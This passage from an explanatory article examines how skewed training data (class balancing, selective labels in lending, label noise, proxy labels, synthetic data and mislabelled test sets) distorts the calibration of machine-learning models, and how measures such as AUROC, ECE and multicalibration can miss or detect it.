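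In every row but the last, the miscalibration is about what a prior shift alone would produce. Such a shift would give a woman with a 20% risk of a malignant tumour a score of about 0.51. Overestimates like this can lead to unnecessary surgery. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues weighed correct referrals against needless ones and found that a clinic would have done better to refer nobody than to refer women whom a balanced model scored at 0.3 or more.

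Balancing generally did not improve discrimination. In the simulations, the median AUROC after balancing was never higher than without it, and in the ovarian data all the models had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. Andersen and colleagues found average changes in AUROC between −0.002 and −0.01 across their datasets. They saw one clear gain, from 0.88 to 0.91, in a model that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care, but its Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. That model and one for cardiovascular death were badly calibrated even without balancing, so training on the natural frequency does not guarantee good calibration.

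### A moved threshold

Balancing makes a model find more of the positive cases at a threshold of 0.5. In the ovarian data, the logistic regression model trained without balancing correctly identified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. After balancing, the models identified roughly 70 to 75% of the malignant tumours and about three-quarters of the benign ones.

Lowering the threshold has the same effect as balancing the data. By the prior-shift formula, when a balanced model gives a score of 0.5, the correct odds are 1 × (deployment odds / 1), so the true chance equals the overall frequency of the event. Since 19.2% of the training tumours were malignant, using 0.5 on the balanced model should pick out much the same patients as using 0.192 on the unbalanced one. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tried this lower threshold and got similar results to balancing, and doctors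 could still use the model's probabilities.

The case for balancing is stronger with some other types of model. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations with six algorithms and four balancing methods. The table shows some of the results for an event that occurs in 2% of cases, with about 1,800 training cases. Each cell gives the median AUROC, then the calibration slope, which is the factor by which one would have to multiply the log-odds to correct their spread. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the scores are too extreme.

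| Algorithm | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.54 | 0.84, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.84, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.14 | 0.80, 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.82, 1.18 | 0.81, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.48 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.22 |

Balancing helped the support vector machine and the random forest rank cases, although neither did better than plain logistic regression on the original data, and XGBoost got worse. XGBoost's calibration slope of 0.25 after oversampling means that its log-odds were spread about four times too widely. The prior-shift formula can't repair this, because it moves all the log-odds by the same amount and so doesn't change their spread. When Carriero and colleagues corrected the general level of each model's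 scores, the slopes didn't change.

Repeating or inventing cases changes more than the frequency of the event. Andersen and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit positives that it sees many times. Theoretical work reviewed by Intharah and colleagues has also shown that the cases SMOTE invents generally follow a different distribution from real ones. This breaks the assumption behind the formula and may be why SMOTE's intercept in the diabetes data was so far from the predicted value.

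The broadest evidence for balancing is a 2019 benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, described by Intharah and colleagues. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 for a decision tree and from 0.86 to 0.90 for a support vector machine. But the benchmark did not include stronger algorithms, such as boosted trees, or a model with an adjusted decision threshold. When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no clear difference to the AUROC. A threshold chosen on the training data gave a better balance between catching positives and clearing negatives than SMOTE did. In their tests of TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pretrained on many artificial tables, SMOTE worsened both the ranking and the Brier score.

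Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies in the medical literature that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Oversampling made calibration worse in nine, did no harm in four, and had mixed results in one. The finding that oversampling harms calibration applies only to tabular data. For image collections with many rare classes, Intharah and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on the unbalanced images are more overconfident than those trained on balanced ones.

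Few people who use SMOTE would notice the damage it does to their predicted probabilities. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of it in full and found calibration checks in only two.

### Loans that a bank never made

Sometimes the sample is skewed because earlier decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. A bank, for example, can't observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid a loan. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this selective labels problem in lending and criminal justice. In lending, a common response is to train and test the model on approved applicants as if they represented all applicants.

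Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same income and debts on record. A loan officer interviews them and learns who has a secure job, but doesn't record it. The officer then lends mostly to people with secure jobs.

| | Applicants | Would default | Loans granted | Defaults on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 600 | 30 (5%) | 540 | 27 |
| No secure job | 400 | 120 (30%) | 60 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 600 | 45 (7.5%) |

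A model trained on the granted loans will give all these applicants a risk of 7.5%, half the true figure. It will appear perfectly calibrated when tested on other granted loans, because those borrowers passed the same interview. The score is correct as long as the officer keeps choosing the borrowers. But when the bank drops the interviews and lends to everyone with a score below 10%, it grants all 1,000 loans, and 15% of the borrowers default.

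The prior-shift correction doesn't solve this. Suppose there are also 1,000 richer applicants, all of whom get loans and 3% of whom default. The default rate is 4.7% among the granted loans but would be 9% if everyone had borrowed, so the formula roughly doubles all the odds. The first group's score rises from 7.5% to 14%, close to its true default rate, but the richer group's score also rises, from 3%, which was already correct, to nearly 6%.

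Another remedy gives more weight to granted loans that resemble the refused applications. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that this assumes the risk of default doesn't depend on whether the bank granted the loan. That assumption fails in the example, because the officer knew something that the records leave out. All the first group's records are identical, so reweighting them can't recover the missing defaults. Another approach, based on work by the economist James Heckman, models the bank's decision and the borrower's default together.

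Even without hidden information, the model's predictions are guesses for kinds of applicant that the bank has always refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) points out that models based on decision trees can't extrapolate beyond the values found among accepted applicants. If the bank has never lent to anyone earning less than €20,000, and 8% of borrowers earning €20,000 to €25,000 default, a tree may put everyone below €25,000 in the same group. It would then also assign a risk of 8% to an applicant who earns €5,000.

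*Fighting Sampling Bias* proposes guessing the missing outcomes of refused applicants. A simpler model scores these applicants, and the engineers add those with the highest and lowest scores to the training data as if their outcomes were known. They add more presumed defaulters than presumed repayers, to bring the default rate closer to that of all applicants. But the guesses still come from a model that learned from accepted applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) says that testing such a method properly requires actual outcomes for both accepted and refused applicants. A bank can get those only by lending to some people it would normally turn down.

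### Small groups in the sample

A sample can have the right overall frequency of an outcome and still contain too few people or pumps of some kind. The effect on that group's scores depends on how flexible the model is.

Suppose a utility has 1,000 strongly vibrating pumps, 950 from maker A and 50 from maker B. Of A's pumps, 40% fail, but only 10% of B's do, because B's vibrate strongly even when in good condition. A model that doesn't take the maker into account must give them all the same score. The score with the lowest loss is the overall failure rate, (380 + 5)/1,000 = 38.5%. That is 1.5 percentage points too low for A's pumps and 28.5 points too high for B's. If the sample had equal numbers from each maker, the score would be 25%, which is 15 points off for both. Changing a group's share moves the error from one group to the other without removing it.

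A more flexible model can learn a separate rate for each maker. With 5 failures among 50 pumps, it would estimate 10% for B, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. This estimate isn't pulled towards the majority. If the sample had only five of B's pumps, there would be a 59% chance that none of them failed, in which case a model that simply matched the data would estimate B's risk as zero. With either sample, the user would see a single number and not how few pumps it is based on. Engineers often limit a model's flexibility to prevent such extreme estimates, but this brings back some of the pull towards the majority.

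*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) used simulated and real data to test the effect of including group membership as a model input. When the same inputs implied different risks in different groups, models without group membership were miscalibrated for those groups. In the simulations, models with it were calibrated in every case. Including it made no difference when the groups' other inputs barely overlapped, presumably because a model could infer the group from those inputs.

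*When does Subgroup Balance Matter* (2025) varied groups' shares of the training data in three real datasets. Some groups' accuracy rose with their share, while others' did not depend on it. In a collection of skin-lesion images, for example, the model was sensitive to how many images came from each source. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so raising a group's share by ten percentage points would improve its accuracy by at most about 1.4 points. The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each answer, but did not measure calibration.

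Collecting more data can also introduce a new prior shift. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added patients from other sources to the training data for intensive-care models, which changed how often the outcome occurred in each group. Whether the added data helped a group depended heavily on how far the model's average prediction was from that group's real rate. Choosing sources carefully and then recalibrating the scores generally worked better than doing either alone, though this study too measured the results by accuracy.

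One method meant to make models fairer removes information about group membership by training a network so that its internal activity looks the same for both groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (2026) tested this method when the groups' outcome frequencies differed between training and use. For the group in which the outcome was rarer, the calibration slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06 on one dataset and from 0.98 to 0.51 on another, so the scores became far too extreme. For the other group, the scores became too cautious. Ordinary training didn't distort the slopes in this way, but the scores were still off by a different amount for each group, so no single prior-shift correction could have fixed both.

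## How do wrong labels and low-grade data skew it?

A sample with every kind of pump in the right proportion can still skew a model if someone recorded the wrong outcome for some of them. A mechanic might tick the wrong box, or a crew might restart a failed pump at night without recording the failure. These errors, called label noise, can make a model's confidence too low or too high, depending largely on how closely the model fits its training records.

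### What an ideal learner does with wrong labels

The usual training loss is lowest when a model outputs the true probabilities of the labels. If some labels are wrong, these are the probabilities of what people recorded, which may differ from the probabilities of what happened. The relation follows from a formula that Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use for annotators who make mistakes:

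learned score = a + (b − a) × m

Here m is the true chance that a pump fails, a is the chance that the records show a sound pump as failed, and b is the chance that they show a failed pump as failed. If a random 10% of labels are flipped, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. If 30% of failures go unrecorded and there are no other errors, a is 0 and b is 0.7.

| True chance of failure | Learned score, 10% of labels flipped | Learned score, 30% of failures unrecorded |
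|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.007 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.693 |

Random flips pull every score towards 0.5, so the model is underconfident. No score crosses 0.5, so accuracy at that threshold doesn't change. The relative error is large for rare events, and a pump with a 1% risk gets a score almost eleven times its true risk.

Unrecorded failures lower every score by 30%, so a pump with a 0.60 chance of failing scores 0.42 and looks as if it probably won't fail. The utility that overhauls pumps scoring above 0.6 would overhaul only those with a true risk above 0.86 (0.6/0.7). In both cases the scores still rank the pumps correctly, so an AUROC measured against true outcomes doesn't reveal the problem.

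A utility that knew a and b could reverse the formula: (0.892 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.99. But the formula assumes that the error rates are the same for all pumps with the same true outcome. If crews mostly miss failures at remote stations, no single pair of values for a and b will fit every pump.

Simple models seem to behave much like the ideal learner. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) retrained a softmax regression, which has a single layer of weights, at 40 levels of label noise. As the noise increased, the model's certainty and accuracy both fell.

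### Memorised mistakes

Large networks can also memorise wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones. Their networks still learned to give the random label for every training image, but did no better than chance on new images.

The loss for a single record reaches zero when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1. A network large enough to tell all its records apart can achieve this for every record, but an ideal learner can't, because pumps with the same readings have conflicting labels.

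In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) worked out how wrong labels affect calibration for an imaginary training set that contains every possible input exactly once. A network that memorises this set is 100% confident in every prediction, so its ECE equals its error rate. Suppose the readings determine the outcome completely and 20% of the labels are wrong. The memorising network is then right 80% of the time, while the ideal learner is 80% confident and always right. Both have an ECE of 0.2, but the memorising network is overconfident and the ideal learner is underconfident.

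Real training sets don't contain every possible input, and memorising a wrong label for one photograph doesn't necessarily ruin the answers for others. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) found in *ProSelfLC* that a network trained on noisy labels for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, was overconfident on its training images but only slightly miscalibrated on test images.

The same network can be underconfident early in training and overconfident later. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found that networks first predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled examples, and only later memorise the wrong ones. According to Wang and colleagues, a network trained on very noisy labels is much less confident in that early phase than its accuracy warrants. The point at which engineers stop training therefore affects both the direction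 and the size of the calibration error.

Knowing the exact label error rates doesn't stop a network from memorising wrong labels. Feng and colleagues trained a network with a loss that corrects for the true rates. Its accuracy rose early, then fell to that of a network trained without the correction. The correction did improve calibration when they took a network that had already learned useful features from other data and trained only a single layer on top, which has much less capacity to memorise.

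### An experiment that varied the noise

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) changed known shares of the training labels and measured calibration on clean labels. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It takes a message and a question, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives a probability for each possible answer. They trained it on 2,818 examples written and labelled by a language model, then tested it on 1,065 new examples from the same source.

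| Training labels changed | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4 |
| 20%, each to a commonly confused answer | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9 |

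The model was underconfident overall in every noisy run, by roughly the amount expected of an ideal learner. For the three random cases, multiplying the clean model's confidence by the share of labels left unchanged gives 84%, 75% and 56%, slightly above the measured values.

With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE fell slightly, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Anyone tracking only accuracy and ECE would have missed this change.

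In the last row, the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, every changed label on a login question became "password problems". Such mistakes reinforce one another, and they reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones at the same rate. Yet the ECE was lower than with random mistakes, because accuracy had dropped closer to the model's reduced confidence.

Each result with noisy labels comes from a single run. Part of the underconfidence may also come from recalibration. The training program set aside a tenth of the examples to adjust the model's confidence, and those contained the same share of wrong labels. Even a network that had memorised the wrong labels in its training data would have become less confident at this step.

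The runs were also short, with four passes through the data. In a separate test with no added noise, Khan and Misri trained on 143 examples and increased the number of passes from 4 to 54. The ECE rose from 6.7 to 20.6 points, while accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. They didn't combine long training with noisy labels, so their results can't show when the direction would reverse.

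These studies suggest that a model ends up underconfident when it is small, has few adjustable layers or stops training early. A large network is likely to be overconfident if it trains until it fits nearly every label and nobody recalibrates it afterwards. The CIFAR-100 result shows that it is harder to predict how overconfident the network will be on new cases.

### Recalibrating on wrong labels

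A model trained on perfect labels can become less well calibrated if engineers recalibrate it on bad ones. Hanada and Futami trained several kinds of model on the original labels of four tabular datasets. They then recalibrated the models with three methods, using the averaged answers of two to four simulated annotators, each with their own error rates. The expected calibration error (ECE) against the original labels rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method. On a dataset about income, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, raised it from 0.066 to 0.122.

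Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the extra labels contain the same share of errors. A majority vote among annotators helps only partly. Suppose three people label each pump, and each independently misses 30% of failures. At least two of them will miss a given failure 21.6% of the time, so a true failure chance of 0.60 becomes 0.47, instead of 0.42 with one annotator. If all three miss the same hard cases, the vote won't help at all.

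Hanada and Futami also tested real human labels, for photographs of animals and vehicles. Recalibration to the annotators' average answers reduced the ECE measured against those answers from 0.028 to 0.005, but increased it against the dataset's original labels. (Errors in test labels distort any ECE calculated from them. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains for random errors, they change the measured accuracy in each bin and leave the confidence as it was.)

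### Labels for the wrong quantity

Sometimes every label is accurate but measures a stand-in for what the user cares about. Such labels are called proxy labels.

The best-known example is a commercial model that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

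The scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups as predictions of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection into the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The reason is that the label was cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to poorer access to care and to differences in how the health system treats them. Even without race as an input, the model correctly predicted that the system would spend less on these patients.

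Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically. The figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the model's manufacturer on national data covering 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and a label that combined health with cost reduced this gap by 84%.

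The scores already matched cost, so checking them against cost would not have revealed this, and recalibrating them to cost would not have fixed it. To find the problem, someone had to obtain a second label and compare the scores with it.

### When people disagree about the answer

Each case so far has had a true answer, even if the records got it wrong, but many language tasks may not have one. One standard task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and careful readers often disagree. Datasets usually keep only the majority's answer.

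Joris Baan, Wilker Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that this makes the usual test of calibration misleading. Suppose that for each pair of sentences in a test set, 60 out of 100 people choose one answer and 40 choose another. A model that reproduces this split gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6. When scored against the majority's answers, it is right every time with a confidence of 0.6, so it has an ECE of 0.4 and appears badly underconfident. Recalibration would push its confidence towards 1 and hide the disagreement.

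Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 people's answers for each example. They proposed comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers, one example at a time. Their measures test whether the model gives each answer the right share, puts the answers in the right order and is as uncertain overall as people are. The comparison requires many answers per example, but most datasets have only a few.

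This seems to conflict with Hanada and Futami's finding that recalibration to the annotators' average makes a model worse, but the targets differ. A photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, so a wrong answer is an error to remove, but a reader who interprets an ambiguous sentence differently may not have made an error. Disagreement can come from both ambiguity and carelessness, and it may not be possible to separate them using the labels alone.

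### Low-grade text

A language model's labels are the next words in its training text, so false statements act as wrong labels. If seven of ten web pages answer a question correctly, an ideal learner trained on those pages would give the correct answer a probability of 0.7. If other sites then copy one of the wrong pages eight times, only 7 of 18 pages are correct, and the probability drops to 0.39. In both cases the model is calibrated to the text rather than to the facts.

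Both problems are common in real training data. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists factual errors, grammatical errors and contradictions among the defects of web text, and cites studies that found near-duplicates of 3 to 14% of the text in some datasets. Wu also cites a study in which deliberately planted false material, amounting to 0.001% of the training data, harmed a model's answers without affecting its scores on standard tests. These figures don't measure how far the model's confidence moves.

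### Training on a model's own output

Developers increasingly train language models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The main concern is the loss of rare cases. Suppose a model has learned that 1% of pumps have a certain fault, and it generates 100 pump records. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them has the fault. If none does, a new model trained only on those records would have no example of the fault and might give it a probability near zero. Any later model trained on the new model's output would have no example either.

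*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), made this concern widely known. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the models produced nonsense. But when each generation's training data included 10% of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse.

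Critics objected that developers rarely throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed mathematically that, in a simple model, error stays below a fixed limit if each generation adds synthetic data to the existing collection instead of replacing it. Their experiments with language models and image generators also avoided collapse. But in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Researchers in this debate have studied error and variety much more than confidence.

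Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, claim that calibration gets worse before accuracy does. They trained Pythia, a family of open language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on five tasks with up to 50% synthetic data, which they did not filter for errors. If they are right, developers could use the ECE as an early warning of falling accuracy.

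The claim rests mainly on one case, a model with 6.9 billion parameters that was trained on data that was 30% synthetic and tested on school mathematics problems. After one round, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while its accuracy barely changed, from 24.1% to 23.8%. Accuracy fell clearly only in the second round, to 21.3%.

But three other tables in the same paper give an accuracy of 19.3% for what appears to be the same model, task, share of synthetic data and round. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by six points in that round. If accuracy fell to 23.8%, nearly all of this growth came from higher confidence. If it fell to 19.3%, 4.8 of the six points came from lower accuracy, and the ECE gave no advance warning.

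The paper has other inconsistencies and gaps. Du and colleagues say their formula for how much synthetic data a model can safely be trained on fits their results well, but it gives about 16% for the largest model, compared with their own estimate of 27% in the same passage. They describe Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generators, although it included language models. They define confidence as the highest probability among the possible answers, but don't explain how they applied this to a mathematics solution with many steps. They also report that their warning signal was right 91% of the time, although only about 60 of their 300 runs went past the first round.

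Synthetic data could still plausibly raise a model's confidence. Du and colleagues generated text with two common settings, a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words, and a cutoff that keeps the top 90% of the probability, which drops the least likely words. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, these settings will produce them 78%, 22% and 0% of the time. A second model that learned these frequencies perfectly would be more confident in the first word than the original model was, and would give the third a probability of zero. The effect on accuracy could be small, since the first word is still the most likely. The contradictory accuracy figures can't show whether confidence rises early enough to serve as a warning.

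## Why does miscalibration go unnoticed?

In the water utility example, crews leave 30% of pump failures unrecorded, so pumps with a 0.60 chance of failing get a score of 0.42. The engineers test the model on a random fifth of the records, set aside before training, but the crews missed 30% of the failures there too. Among pumps with a score of 0.42, 42% are therefore recorded as failing, and the reliability diagram looks perfect.

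Held-out data usually have the same gaps and kinds of error as the training data, so testing a model on them can only show whether it matches the records.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. A program flagged examples whose labels seemed unlikely given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this count, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of sketches.

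The program missed many errors. When experts examined ImageNet photos that it had not flagged, they found fault with 16% of the labels, although in more than half of these cases the photo simply fitted two labels. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the error rate for ImageNet was closer to 20% than their first figure of 6%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 photos in the same set. The team estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong and found that a third of the photos show objects from more than one class.

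Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in the ImageNet test set barely changed how 34 image classifiers ranked on the whole set, but nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photos. On those photos, NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels. If the share of these photos in the test set rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 when scored against the corrected labels.

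How the photos were found may explain part of this reversal. The program relied on ResNet-50's predictions, and a photo counted as correctable only if the workers agreed with the program's alternative label. This probably favoured models similar to ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place.

Volkov and colleagues' relabelling avoids this problem by covering every photo, and it shows a similar pattern. The table gives accuracy against the new labels for photos with a single label.

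| Model | Original label right | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP2-g, trained on images with text | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4, a general language model that accepts images | 80.9% | 46.1% |

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models, of which EVA-02 was the best on the first group and the worst on the second. They caution that their annotators could see other models' suggestions, which may have biased the annotators towards those models' answers.

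A model that has learned the labellers' mistakes can look well calibrated while being overconfident. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned documents and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that matches 98.8% of the labels must reproduce most of the wrong ones, and it can be right about at most 90.7% of the documents (89.5% with correct labels, plus the 1.2% where it disagrees with the label). An average confidence of 98.8% would match the model's measured accuracy but exceed its true accuracy by at least eight points. The audit also found that 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could get these right by recalling the training page.

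Engineers who look for a model's mistakes may find mostly bad labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the ImageNet photos that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all photos. Only about one in nine of the collected photos had a correct label and showed a single kind of object.

Tests for language models have wrong labels too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to choose the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to a language model that weighed several strong models' judgements. Some of the errors came unchanged from older datasets. This method can't find a wrong answer that strong models have learned to repeat.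 One model in the study, built to rate other models' answers, chose the official answer on 78% of the questions flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The benchmark's answers may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark.

### What AUROC leaves out

Even with perfect labels, the usual measures can miss miscalibration. The recalibrated pump model gives 800 pumps a score of 0.1 and 200 pumps a score of 0.5, and both scores match the actual rates. Squaring every score would change them to 0.01 and 0.25, which are too low, but the pumps would stay in the same order, so a measure based only on ranking would give the same result.

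| | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| Failures implied by the scores | 180 | 58 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.122 |

Squaring numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same, as it does after any adjustment that preserves the order. But a utility that stocked spare parts for 58 failures would run out, because 180 pumps will fail. Balancing the training data had a similar effect on the ovarian tumour models, except that it made their scores too high.

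### Errors that cancel out

Calibration measures can also miss errors, because they average over everyone with the same score. Suppose a model gives all pumps a score of 0.30. The failure rate is 28% among the nine-tenths that stand indoors and 48% among the tenth that stand outdoors. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.30

so the model is perfectly calibrated, although its score for outdoor pumps is 18 points too low.

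Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter condition called multicalibration. It starts from a list of groups, which may overlap, and a permitted error α. For every group S on the list and every score v, it requires that

|P(event | score = v, member of S) − v| ≤ α

with an exception for scores that very few members of a group receive. A group can be anything that a simple calculation can pick out from the inputs, such as "outdoors and over 15 years old". The longer the list, the stronger the guarantee.

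Their algorithm adjusts the scores of a model that already exists:

1. Look for a group and a score where the observed frequency differs from the score by more than α.
2. Shift the scores of those cases by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group is left.

In the example, the prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.48 for outdoor pumps and falls to 0.28 for indoor ones. When groups overlap, correcting one can make another miscalibrated, so the algorithm has to recheck them. The corrections must eventually end because each one lowers the average squared error. Moving the predictions for a share w of the cases by a distance d lowers this error by wd², which is 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0032 for the outdoor pumps. For the same reason, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy.

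Multicalibration takes more data than ordinary calibration. A model can achieve ordinary calibration by predicting the average for every pump, and estimating an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the list of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks. Reducing the error from ten percentage points to one would then take roughly 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for ordinary calibration. With a fixed list, about 1/ε² examples are enough, but ten overlapping groups can divide the pumps into as many as 1,024 combinations, and a simple method needs enough cases in each.

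It is less clear whether models need this treatment. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets and found that models with good overall calibration also tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups. Extra processing could help models that were initially poorly calibrated, but ordinary recalibration was sometimes enough. A model that gives everyone the same score is an extreme case, since most models already use the inputs that define the groups.

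Meta reports wider benefits in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). The paper says that companies have made little use of multicalibration, partly because someone has to list the groups by hand. Meta's method instead trains decision trees on the inputs and the model's own score, so the trees find the regions where the score is off. In live tests, it did better than Platt scaling, which fits a single correction curve to all scores, for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models, the ECE improved for 86%. These are Meta's own results, and they show how many models improved, but not by how much.

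Multicalibration only covers groups that the inputs can identify. It wouldn't have helped the bank whose loan officer knew who had a secure job but never wrote it down. It also relies on the outcome labels, so a model can be multicalibrated to a proxy label such as cost.

### Problems with measuring ECE

If the bins are poorly chosen, the ECE can be low even when the scores have large errors. Suppose 100 pumps have a score of 0.61 and 91 of them fail, while another 100 have a score of 0.69 and 39 fail. Both scores are off by 30 points. If a single bin covers 0.60 to 0.70, its average score is 0.65 and its failure rate is 65%, so the ECE is zero. If that bin is split at 0.65, the ECE is 0.30. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives a similar constructed example, in which extreme miscalibration produced an ECE of only 0.003.

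Narrower bins reduce this kind of cancellation, but they contain fewer cases, so chance plays a larger part. In a bin of n cases with a true frequency of p, a perfectly calibrated model will still show an average gap of about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. With 200 cases spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07. With 20 bins, it would be about 0.10, and with 20,000 cases in ten bins, about 0.007. So a hospital that tests a model on 200 patients and gets 0.07 can't tell from this whether the model is miscalibrated. Comparing the figure with one from a hospital that tested more patients would also be misleading.

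Tax and colleagues use a measure that avoids bins. They sort the cases by score, find the run of neighbouring cases where the predicted and actual numbers of events differ most, and divide that difference by the total number of cases. For the 200 pumps above, the result is at least 0.15, because the 100 pumps with a score of 0.61 had 30 more failures than predicted. Dividing the result by the standard deviation expected from chance shows how strong the evidence is. An error of 0.05 might be 20 standard deviations in one dataset and 2 in another, where it could easily be chance.

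Noisy test labels add to the uncertainty. An analyst can correct the ECE for them, but Hanada and Futami show that the correction introduces errors from the estimated noise rates, in addition to those from binning and sampling.

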